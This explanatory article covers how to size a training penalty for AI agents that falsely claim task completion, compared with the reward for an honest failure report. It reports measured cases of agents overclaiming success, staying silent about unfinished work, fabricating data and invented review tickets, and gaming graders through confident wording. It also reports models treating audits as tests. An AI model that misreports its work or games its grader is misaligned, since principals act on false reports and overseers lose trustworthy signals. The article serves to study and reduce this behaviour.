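# How large the penalty for faked task completion should be, compared with the reward for an honest failure report

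## Why a pass-or-fail reward pays agents to fake success

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, answering customers and changing database records. When it stops, it normally reports how the task went, and the report can be false. A coding agent may say it fixed a bug that is still there. A customer-service agent may tell someone that a refund is on its way when none has been issued. Developers who train agents with rewards can discourage false reports by subtracting points whenever a check finds one. They then have to decide how many points to subtract, and how many to give an agent that truthfully says it failed.

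The size of the penalty matters because a very common reward scheme, one point for a pass and nothing for a fail, favours false reports of success over honest reports of failure. This happens whenever the check misses some of the false reports, even if nobody intends it.

### Agents, principals, graders and rewards

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent as working over many turns, calling tools, changing the state of its environment and adapting to the results. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The principal is the person or organisation the agent works for, who gains or loses by the work. The principal isn't always the person typing. When a shop's support agent chats with a customer, for example, the principal is the shop.

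The grader that scores an episode may be a set of automated tests, a database query, a human reviewer or another language model. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The grader for a coding agent is typically a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems, passes a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. This kind of grader returns pass or fail, and the training reward is often simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

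In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more frequent and the behaviour in low-scoring attempts rarer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes how one training procedure, GRPO, determines which scores count as high. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and reinforces the answers above it. If another attempt in the group earned 1, a reward of 0 is below the average, so the behaviour that earned it becomes rarer.

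An agent can learn to fake success without intending to deceive, because the adjustment depends on what the agent did and what reward it earned, whatever its motive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports it sampled, and describes a case from a real session that looks more like carelessness. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A grader that accepted the agent's original claim would have given the failed repair the same reward as a working one.

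A false success claim is any report that work was done when it was not, whether or not the agent knew. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares what an agent reports with what its transcript shows and infers nothing about intent.

A model's beliefs about its grader can affect how often it lies, even though they don't change how the reward is calculated. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards finishing the task or being honest. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke promises and fabricated reports far more when it believed the grader rewarded completion, while a version from early in training behaved much the same under either belief.

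### Four ways an episode can end

An agent that stops work either claims success or reports failure. With a grader that sometimes lets a false claim through, four endings need telling apart:

| How the episode ends | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|
| True success claim | 1 |
| False success claim that the grader catches | 0 |
| False success claim that the grader misses | 1 |
| Honest failure report | 0 |

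An honest failure report is a truthful statement that the task, or a stated part of it, remains undone. (A grader can also err the other way and flag a true claim as false. Under a pass-or-fail reward this costs the agent a point it deserved, but it has no bearing on tasks that the agent failed.)

Take a task that the agent cannot do, and suppose that the grader catches 80% of false claims. A fake then earns 0 four times out of five and 1 the fifth time:

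0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

An agent that fakes success on a hundred such tasks earns about 20 points in total, while honest failure reports earn 0.

A better grader narrows the gap between the rewards for faking success and honestly reporting failure, but never reverses it. At a catch rate of 0.99, the fake still earns 0.01 on average. Few graders catch everything. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward that relies on tests rewards every buggy program they miss. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that language models used as graders tend to take a confident closing message as evidence that the work happened.

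Under a pass-or-fail reward, even a perfect grader would give a faked success the same score as an honest failure report. The customer service benchmark tau2-bench comes close to this case, because it compares the final state of the environment with the correct one and ignores what the agent said about it. Advani observes that the benchmark gives the same reward of 0 to an agent that says it cannot help and an agent that announces a refund it never made. Training on that reward would therefore not favour the honest agent.

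Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for question answering in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and gives every "I don't know" a 0. Under such a grader, "I don't know" is never the model's best response, whatever the model believes about which answers are right. They compare this to a school exam, where a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark, and they list SWE-bench among the benchmarks that grade this way. A student gains from guessing because some guesses are right, but an agent can gain from faking success even when its work is certainly wrong, since the grader sometimes passes wrong work. An agent that is unsure whether its repair works has both reasons to claim success.

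Suppose GRPO samples ten attempts at the impossible task, of which five are fakes and five are honest reports, and the grader catches four of the fakes. The uncaught fake earns 1 and the other nine attempts earn 0, so the average is 0.1. The uncaught fake is 0.9 above the average, and each of the others is 0.1 below it. The fakes total 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 and the honest reports total −0.5, so the training step shifts the agent from honest reports toward faking. If the grader catches all five fakes, the step changes nothing, because the fakes and the honest reports all earn 0.

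Experiments with question answering agree with this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard binary reward as giving zero to both wrong answers and expressions of uncertainty. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a two-valued reward, which scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, with one that scored them between right and wrong answers. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the two-valued reward, while the model kept abstaining to a meaningful degree under the other. An agent's failure report differs somewhat from an abstention, since the agent has acted and knows something about the result, but the scoring problem is the same.

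A model can learn to fake success even when honesty is rewarded almost as well. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small language model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The answer "it follows" earned a fixed reward with no proof required. On puzzles where the statement did not follow, the honest answer earned a larger reward, but only at random, so its average reward was 92% of that for falsely answering "it follows". After 160 training steps, all three models trained this way gave the honest answer at most 0.2% of the time. The difference in reward was not the only cause, because "it follows" was correct on other puzzles, and rewarding it there made the model more likely to say it everywhere. Rewarding an agent's genuine successes could plausibly make it more likely to say "task complete" in the same way. Still, these models stopped giving an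 honest answer that earned 92% as much as the false one, and a pass-or-fail reward gives an honest failure report nothing.

It is harder to establish whether this mechanism explains the false claims of commercial agents. Smyth and colleagues found that the agents they tested were misleading in 80% of the file reviews they left incomplete. They consider a reward for apparent completion a possible cause, but did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also note that training often gives a single reward at the end of a whole episode, so a false sentence in the report can be reinforced by a reward that other work earned.

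The same paper gives a competing explanation in which the grader is never fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, training could not favour doing the work over announcing it, because the two always occurred together. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where the work takes a lot of effort but announcing it still takes little. A penalty could correct this only if the agent failed some of the training tasks, since otherwise there would be no false claims to penalise.

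### A bug fix and a refund

Two invented cases make the problem concrete. Any numbers attached to them, like the catch rate of 0.8 above, are illustrations and not measurements.

In the bug-fix example, a company has a coding agent fix a bug in its software. The agent changes the code, and the tests pass because none of them covers the case that triggers the bug. The agent then reports the bug as fixed, although it isn't. A developer accepts the change based on the report, and the company discovers that the bug is still there when it reappears in use.

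In the refund example, a customer asks a shop's support agent for their money back. The agent replies that it has issued the refund, but it never sent the payment. The shop treats the matter as closed until the customer gets tired of waiting and complains. Advani gives an example of the same pattern, in which an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

The damage in both cases comes from people relying on the agent's report without finding out that it is false. The cases differ in how easily a grader could have known. A quick check of the payment records shows whether a refund exists, but a test suite can pass a repair that fails on an input nobody thought to try.

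### Penalising the fakes that the grader catches

The serious losses come from fakes that nobody catches. A fake caught in time does the principal comparatively little harm, because the developer can send the change back or the shop can still issue the refund. In training, however, the grader can subtract points only for the fakes it flags, and every fake it misses earns a full point. The penalty for caught fakes therefore has to account for the missed ones too.

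At a catch rate of 0.8, the grader flags four out of five fakes and rewards the other one. The four penalties together have to cancel the point that the fifth fake earned. If the reward is also meant to reflect the principal's losses from false claims, the four penalties have to cover those losses too. At a catch rate of 0.2, one penalty has to offset four fakes that got through. The size of the penalty should therefore depend on both how much the principal stands to lose and how often the grader catches fakes.

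Kalai and colleagues remark that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the likely harm in the real world, but they set the idea aside as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This seems right for a public benchmark that serves everyone. But someone who trains one agent for one kind of work knows the application and has some idea of the users, so they can at least attempt to estimate the harm.

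Five quantities enter the calculation:

- *d*, the catch rate: the share of false success claims that the training grader flags.
- *f*, the false alarm rate: the share of true success claims that the training grader wrongly flags.
- *P*, the penalty: the number that training subtracts when the grader flags a claim as false.
- *h*, the honest-failure reward: what an honest failure report earns, which is 0 unless stated otherwise.
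- *D*, the expected loss from a false claim: the principal's average loss per false claim, in units where a true success is worth 1.

A success claim that the grader does not flag earns a reward of 1, whether or not it is true. A pass-or-fail reward sets both *P* and *h* to 0 and leaves out *D*.

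## Deciding which reports to penalise and how reliably they can be caught

The values of *d* and *f* depend on which reports count as false success claims, so that definition has to come before any measurement. Someone who counts only deliberate lies will measure a different catch rate from someone who counts every wrong "done", even with the same grader and episodes.

### Mistakes and knowing fakes

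The refund agent may know that it never sent the payment, or it may have misread an error message as a confirmation. Either way, the customer doesn't get the money and the shop believes the refund was made. A penalty based on the principal's loss should be the same in both cases.

Exempting mistakes would also be hard, because a grader can't observe what an agent knew, and a written reasoning trace doesn't settle it. Advani examined the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which falsely reported success in a larger share of its failures than any other model tested on tau2-bench. Before a false claim, the model tended to reason about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had, which could be called either lying or carelessness.

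Exempting mistakes from the penalty would also make training favour agents that don't check their work. An agent that never opens the payment records never learns that a refund is missing, so all its false claims would pass as mistakes.

Some false claims are bad luck. In the bug-fix example, nothing the agent can see shows that the repair is wrong, but it could still have claimed only that it changed the code and that the existing tests pass. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of report for a real case in which an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. The rewritten report gives the test result and lists startup in the real program as still to be checked. A grader has no reason to flag this report because it is true.

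The reward doesn't need to depend on intent, though intent still matters to researchers who study deception and to developers deciding whether better tests would help more than a penalty.

### Silence about a gap

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. Smyth and colleagues measured this with OverclaimBench, which has five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, and the whole collection fits into the context window of every proprietary model tested. The grader uses the agent's tool records to list the files the agent opened, and counts a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. A model judge then compares the final report with this list.

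Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. Of these 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap, which makes 80.4% misleading. The remaining 19.6% admitted it. Models differed a great deal in how they misled:

| Model | Explicit false claim | Silent about the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
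| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| All 12 models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

A penalty that covered only explicit claims would rarely apply to Grok-4.6, although it misled in about the same share of incomplete reviews as Claude Fable 5.

Such a penalty would also push other agents the same way. Suppose the grader catches 80% of explicit false claims, subtracts 5 for each one it catches, and ignores omissions. An explicit false claim then earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8 on average, and an honest failure report earns 0. A report that describes the work done but omits what was left undone earns 1 every time. Training would move the agent towards reports with such omissions, which leave the principal just as misinformed as false claims do.

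Explicit false claims can become rarer while honesty gets worse, so tracking only those claims can make it look as if honesty has improved. In an experiment without penalties, Smyth and colleagues told six models either to do a review alone or to hand parts of it to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but the share that was misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

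Counting silence as a false claim also makes grading more consistent. In the same study, the judge graded each incomplete review eight times. The verdicts differed in 69 of the 774 reviews, and in 43 of those they varied between an explicit claim and an omission, which doesn't matter under a rule that treats both alike.

Silence may not always be misleading. A good reviewer may search selectively, and a one-page security brief need not list every unopened file. But the OverclaimBench prompt included a question about how agents had scoped the review, so an agent that said nothing about scope had left that question unanswered. A reward designer can similarly require agents to end every episode by stating the task's status and listing what remains undone.

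AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, has agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani found that two of its four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the result, and that in 3,120 episodes the agent wrote no status. If a reward excluded episodes without a status, an agent that had failed would be safest leaving the status blank, so it makes more sense to treat a blank as a claim of success.

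Agents can also overcorrect and withdraw true claims. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that seven places in a program now had a tooltip, but at one of them it had only added the code that a tooltip needs. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the error but also hide the real progress. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a reporting score on three versions of a report about the same work: overstated, accurate and over-cautious. A grader that checks only for false claims gives the accurate and over-cautious versions the same score.

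### Outcomes and actions

A report can make claims about actions, such as "I ran the full test suite", and about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". Either kind can be false while the other is true. A support agent may truthfully say that it submitted a refund request when the payment then failed, and a coding agent may falsely claim to have tested a repair that happens to work. Smyth and colleagues check actions, regardless of the quality of the finished review, while Advani checks outcomes.

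The choice can change the count several times over. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or tune other agents. They compared the final reports from the building and tuning tasks with the agents' own records, and counted a report as false only if the records contradicted it. By that standard, 6 of the 23 building reports and 3 of the 17 tuning reports that claimed completion were false. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was false.

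The building reports look much worse when judged by outcome. When Wang and colleagues ran the finished agents on cases the builders hadn't seen, only 3 of 50 scored above 50 out of 100. So at least 20 of the 23 reports of completion described an agent that scored 50 or less. These reports aren't necessarily all false. An agent can pass the two example cases the builder was given and fail on others, so whether a report is false depends on whether it said "done" or "passes both examples".

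The definition should centre on claims about outcomes, because the principal's loss comes from the outcome. A false claim about an action deserves the penalty when the action was the work requested, as in a file review, or when the principal would use the claim to decide whether to check. In four of the six false building reports, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never been run. A developer who reads "verified" has a reason to skip their own test.

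A record of the action doesn't prove the outcome either. One agent in AgentSWE reported applying a change to a workspace exactly once, but the environment had recorded no such change and the file was still missing. Wang and colleagues note that a "completed" log entry doesn't show that the workspace reached the right state. In the refund example, the grader should look for the payment itself, not a log entry of the agent's request.

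Yang and colleagues built a finer classification from 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The last column of the table below applies the definition above to their four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example | False success claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had pushed the change to the wrong repository | Yes |
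| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", from output showing only that a check had run | Yes, if the principal would rely on the check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A stated cause for silent audio that no test had isolated | No |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Production reported healthy after a health check of the previous version | Yes, if the new work isn't in place |

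A claim can fall into more than one category. The invented bug fix belongs in the first row, in a subtype covering promised behaviour that fails under some condition. That subtype has 71 of the 339 claims. The table includes only errors that somebody noticed, so hard-to-notice errors are probably more common than it suggests.

Faulty explanations can do damage, for instance by leading a developer to investigate the wrong cause. But they aren't claims that work is finished, and a single penalty for every wrong sentence would be hard to match to any particular loss.

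### How common false claims are

Advani studied 9,876 customer-service episodes from tau2-bench, of which 1,730 failed. He used patterns in the closing messages to sort the failures into 616 false successes (36%), 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A grader used in training also has to score the 8,146 successes. If all of those ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of success claims were false (616 out of 8,762). The 7% figure matters more for grading because, when so few claims are false, even a low false alarm rate can produce about as many false alarms as catches.

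The share also varied by domain and model. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims to someone who can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis, and telecom is a single domain with 15 false successes. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

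In AppWorld, agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed episodes where they stated a status. This figure isn't a good guide to current agents, because the models were GPT-4o and others of its time, and the count leaves out the agent designs that always wrote "success".

The best estimate for everyday coding work comes from Yang and colleagues, who annotated 435 reports sampled from real sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. Their count includes wrong explanations, so the share of reports with a false success claim must be somewhat lower.

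AI developers have started publishing similar measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, cites the Claude Fable 5 card as showing that the model summarised its code dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

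In OverclaimBench, the same model, Claude Fable 5, was misleading in 40 of the 53 reviews it left incomplete. The two tests set different tasks and count different things, so both figures can be right. But a low rate in a developer's test doesn't guarantee a low rate on other people's tasks.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company's alignment tests now include impossible tasks. These work well for catching faked completion, since any claim to have completed one is false. But models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum author cheema (2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, which reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a choice. cheema complains that the card says little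 about how this changes the model's behaviour, so the honesty rates from such audits could be too favourable by an unknown amount.

### How well graders catch false claims

Many graders give each claim a suspicion score and flag the claims above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Two common summaries of accuracy are:

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect grader 1.
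- **F1** describes a single threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged claims that really are false, with recall, which is the catch rate under another name: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for false claims and the F1 for true ones.

Neither can stand in for *d* and *f*, which a reward designer needs at the threshold that training will use.

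When a task's outcome is recorded in a database, the grader can check the report against that record. For refunds, this should catch nearly every fake, provided the grader looks at the payment itself. For code, the grader usually checks the end state with a test suite, which catches only what the tests cover.

Comparing the report with tool records works well for claims about actions. In OverclaimBench, software uses the records to list the files the agent opened, and the judge only has to compare the report with that list. A single verdict agreed with the majority of eight repeat verdicts 97.7% of the time, though this measures the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. The method can miss shallow reading. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines, and a claim to have read everything carefully would still pass.

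Advani tested five language models as judges on tau2-bench, using five different prompts and, in some runs, the full task specification. The best AUROC was 0.64, and the judges rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

Yang and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on coding reports. They gave it each report with a searchable record of the session and asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the faithful ones. The tasks differ from Advani's, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model.

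The same researchers also built FaithDetector, a more structured detector, on the same model. It extracts each checkable claim, compares it with the records, and looks for the kinds of error in their classification. Its macro-F1 is 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple question. Its *d* is 0.87 and its *f* is 0.022.

Those rates are per claim, and the average report in the test had nearly six claims. If false alarms were independent, a report with six true claims would have a 1 − 0.978⁶ ≈ 13% chance of at least one false alarm. A designer who subtracts the penalty once per report should therefore measure *f* per report, or have the detector judge only the claim that the task is done.

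Advani also trained simple statistical classifiers on the wording of each episode. On tasks that weren't in their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench. The study reports 0.95 on AppWorld, but that dataset contains only failed episodes, so the figure measures how well the classifier separates false successes from honest failures, which the agent's own status entry already does. It doesn't measure false alarms on true successes.

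For tau2-bench, the study gives recall and precision at several flag rates, and *f* follows from these. If the grader flags a share *r* of all claims with precision *p* and recall *d*, then the share of claims that are false is *b* = *rp*/*d*, and

*f* = *r*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*)

At a flag rate of 10%, the classifier had a precision of 50% and a recall of 72%, so *b* = 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.72 ≈ 0.07 and *f* = 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.93 ≈ 0.054. The table shows the rates for all these graders.

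| Grader | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector (Yang and colleagues), per claim | 87% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple question (Yang and colleagues), per claim | 60% | 4.2% |
| Text classifier (Advani), flagging 5% | 51% | 1.5% |
| Text classifier, flagging 10% | 72% | 5.4% |
| Text classifier, flagging 20% | 89% | 15% |
| Best model judge (Advani), flagging 10% | 13% | 8% |
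| Best model judge, flagging 20% | 25% | 16% |

This calculation also shows a problem with one of the study's headline comparisons, in which the classifier recovers 72% of false successes at a 10% flag rate and the best judge recovers 13%. For the judge, the formula gives *b* ≈ 0.45, so the study seems to have tested the judge on a sample in which nearly half the claims were false, and the classifier on one with about 7%. If 45% of claims are false, a grader that flags 10% of all claims can catch at most 22% of the fakes. It is fairer to compare the two at similar false alarm rates. At a rate of about 15%, the classifier catches 89% of the fakes and the judge 25%, so the classifier is still much better.

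The classifier's rates are probably overstated as well. Its three operating points imply an AUROC of roughly 0.9, which fits the 0.94 it scored when training and test data could share tasks, but not the 0.83 it scored on new tasks. Training it on airline tasks and testing it on retail tasks, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC to about 0.67. A similar classifier reached 0.79 to 0.83 again after it was given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

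A bigger worry for training is that a text classifier reacts to wording, which an agent can change without doing more work. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, the classifiers and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. Reinforcement learning would keep searching for wording that passes, so a text classifier is better suited to choosing episodes for human review than to setting rewards. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about rewards based on their own detector, even though it reads the records.

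### Estimating the catch rate and the false alarm rate

Published rates are only a starting point, because they come from other agents and other tasks. Developers can estimate *d* and *f* for a particular grader by sampling success claims, including silent ones, from the agent in training. People who haven't seen the grader's verdicts then establish which claims are true. *d* is the share of false claims that the grader flagged, and *f* is the share of true claims that it flagged.

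If only 7% of claims are false, a random sample of 400 will contain about 28 fakes, too few for a good estimate of *d*. It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged claims separately and scale up. Suppose the agent made 10,000 success claims and the grader flagged 800 of them:

- People check 200 of the 800 flagged claims and find that 140 (70%) are false. Scaled up, the grader caught about 560 fakes and raised 240 false alarms.
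- People check 400 of the 9,200 unflagged claims and find that 6 (1.5%) are false. Scaled up, the grader missed about 138 fakes.

This gives *d* = 560 / (560 + 138) ≈ 0.80. There are about 9,302 true claims, so *f* = 240 / 9,302 ≈ 0.026.

The estimate of *d* is imprecise because it rests on those 6 missed fakes. A 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 400 is about 0.7% to 3.2%, which corresponds to between 63 and 298 missed fakes, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.90. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into the claims that the grader passed, even though nearly all of them will be true.

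Human checkers can also miss the same fakes as the grader, especially if they look at the same evidence, and more labelling won't fix this error. Suppose there are 100 fakes. The grader catches 70, and the human checkers find those 70 and another 15. The measured catch rate is 70/85 ≈ 0.82, but the true rate is 0.70, because the 15 fakes that both missed are counted as true claims and left out of the calculation.

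This is likely in the bug-fix example. If the grader runs the test suite and the checker reads the results, both will miss a failure on an input that no test covers. It is much less likely with refunds, where the checker can ask the bank. Published figures have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with FaithDetector, in which case its true catch rate is below 87%.

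The remedy is to label reports using evidence the grader doesn't have. For a bug fix, that could mean having an engineer try to reproduce the original fault, or waiting a few weeks to see whether users report it again. For a refund, the evidence could be the bank statement or the customer's complaints.

Another option is to create tasks that the agent can't complete, for example by disabling the payment tool without telling the agent. Every success claim on such a task is false, so *d* is the share that the grader flags, and no labelling is needed. However, these fakes may be easier to catch than natural ones, because a disabled tool leaves an error message in the record and a subtly wrong repair does not. A catch rate from impossible tasks is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

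Labels can also be wrong in ways that make the grader look worse. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent said that an installation command had created a certain file. The annotators accepted this because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked. The flag was counted as a false alarm, though it would have been correct under a stricter standard of evidence. The grader and annotators should use the same written definition, or *f* will partly measure differences between their definitions.

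Finally, *d* and *f* should be estimated separately for each kind of task. A grader might catch 99% of fake refunds and 40% of fake bug fixes. With equal numbers of each, the pooled catch rate would be about 70%, and a penalty based on it would be too large for refunds and too small for bug fixes.

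## Estimating what the principal loses when a false claim is relied on

After a false success claim, either someone finds out in time or people act on it. The expected loss *D* is the average of the two costs, weighted by how often each occurs:

*D* = *uL* + (1 − *u*)*c*

- *u* is the chance that a false claim slips through in use.
- *L* is the loss when people rely on it.
- *c* is the loss when someone catches it first.

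The losses *L* and *c* are both measured relative to an honest failure report. The work is undone either way, so they include only the extra loss from being misinformed, not what it would take to do the work. The unit is the value of a true success, meaning how much better off the principal is with the work done than with an honest report that it wasn't.

### The two examples in numbers

Suppose that a developer's time costs $100 an hour and that a working bug fix saves half an hour of it. A true success is then worth $50. If a reviewer notices that the bug is still there, the company loses half an hour on testing the change and sending it back, so *c* = 1. If nobody notices, the company later spends an hour answering users, an hour and a half tracing a fault that its records list as fixed, and an hour on an unplanned release. That comes to $350, so *L* = 7. With half of the false claims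 slipping through:

*D* = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4

For the refund, suppose that the agent saves ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, which makes a true success worth $5. If a bookkeeper spots the missing payment before the customer complains, sorting it out takes ten minutes, so *c* = 1. If the customer has to complain, the shop spends $15 on staff time, pays a $20 dispute fee and loses an average of $70 in future profit from customers who don't come back. The total is $105, so *L* = 21. The refund itself isn't part of the loss, because the shop owed that money anyway. If nine out of ten false claims slip through:

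*D* = 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 1 = 19

A false bug fix costs $200 and a false refund claim costs $95. But *D* is larger for the refund, because a genuine refund is worth so little that the shop needs 19 of them to make up for one false claim. For training, the relevant figure is the ratio *D*, because a true success of either kind earns one point.

### Slipping through in use and slipping past the grader

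The catch rate *d* is the training grader's, while *u* depends on the people and systems that receive the agent's reports after release, so 1 − *d* is not a reliable estimate of *u*.

For refunds, the chance of catching a fake can be very different in training and in the shop. A training grader that looks up the payment might catch 99% of the fakes, but the shop may not check until it reconciles its accounts. A designer who used the grader's miss rate of 0.01 for *u* would get *D* = 0.01 × 21 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.2 instead of 19.

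If the shop ran the same grader on every report and acted on its flags, *u* would fall a lot. It might still be above 1 − *d*, because an agent trained against one grader tends to keep faking in the ways that grader misses.

Before release, a designer can estimate *u* from the checks that already exist. If code review catches a quarter of false bug fixes and later testing catches a third of the remainder, then *u* = 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5. After release, an audit gives a better figure. Suppose the shop compares last quarter's promised refunds with its bank records and finds 40 that it did not pay at the time. If staff corrected 4 of those before the customer complained, then *u* = 36/40 = 0.9. The audit needs repeating because *u* rises when people stop checking an agent that seems reliable.

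### Why a missing action is harder to notice than broken code

Broken code may still be caught later, by another test or by a colleague who runs it for some other purpose. But a refund that nobody sent produces no error message, and the only person likely to notice is the customer, whom the agent has just told to wait.

Common Dreams (2026) describes one case of each kind, from nearly 700 incidents that the Center for Long-Term Resilience gathered from posts on X. In the first, a coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard bug and invented data to support the claim. The user could check the dashboard, and found out. In the second, xAI's Grok told a user for months that human reviewers were considering their edits to its encyclopedia, and supplied ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. No such review existed, but the user had no way to check.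 The promised waiting times also gave the user a reason to wait before asking.

Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish how large the difference is, and some missing actions are easy to spot. When an agent in the study by Yang and colleagues pushed a change to the wrong repository, the user noticed because the web page for the change still showed conflicts. The value of *u* for a missing action therefore depends on whether its absence is visible somewhere people already look.

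### How the loss grows with later work

A false claim does more harm when people or other agents build on it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a project's pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, when the real total was 10. Recounting was easy, but the wrong number was already in the project's status file, so correcting the main version took another code change. In another case, an agent said a fix was included in a set of changes that had in fact been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A team that believed this could have released the software without the fix.

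Loss can also build up just because time passes. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe a coding agent that set up an oversized cloud database for a small development dataset. The developer found out six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30. The agent had done the task, though wastefully and without a warning, so this wasn't strictly a false success claim. But the bill grew by about $400 a month, and finding the problem after one month would have avoided most of it.

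*L* should therefore be an average over early and late discoveries. In the bug-fix example, suppose the company builds another feature around the faulty code before anyone notices, and reworking that feature takes three and a half hours. *L* then doubles to 14 and *D* rises to 7.5.

### The cost of a claim that someone catches

The best available measurement of *c* comes from Yang and colleagues, who traced what happened after users challenged a claim:

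| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Recorded agent time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

These figures don't measure *L*, because in every case the user noticed. They are also only a rough guide to *c*. The minutes cover the agent's responses and tool use but not the gaps before the user's next message, so they understate *c* by leaving out most of the time people spent reading, testing and typing. They also include time spent finishing and repairing the work, which the principal would have needed even after an honest failure report, and this makes *c* look too large. The data don't show which error is bigger. The half hour in the bug-fix example is of the same order as the measured times, with some allowance for the developer's own time.

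### What missed defects suggest about reliance

OverclaimBench provides some evidence about what a principal can lose by trusting a report. Smyth and colleagues planted known defects in the files that agents had to review, and counted how many each report missed:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
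| Silent about the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

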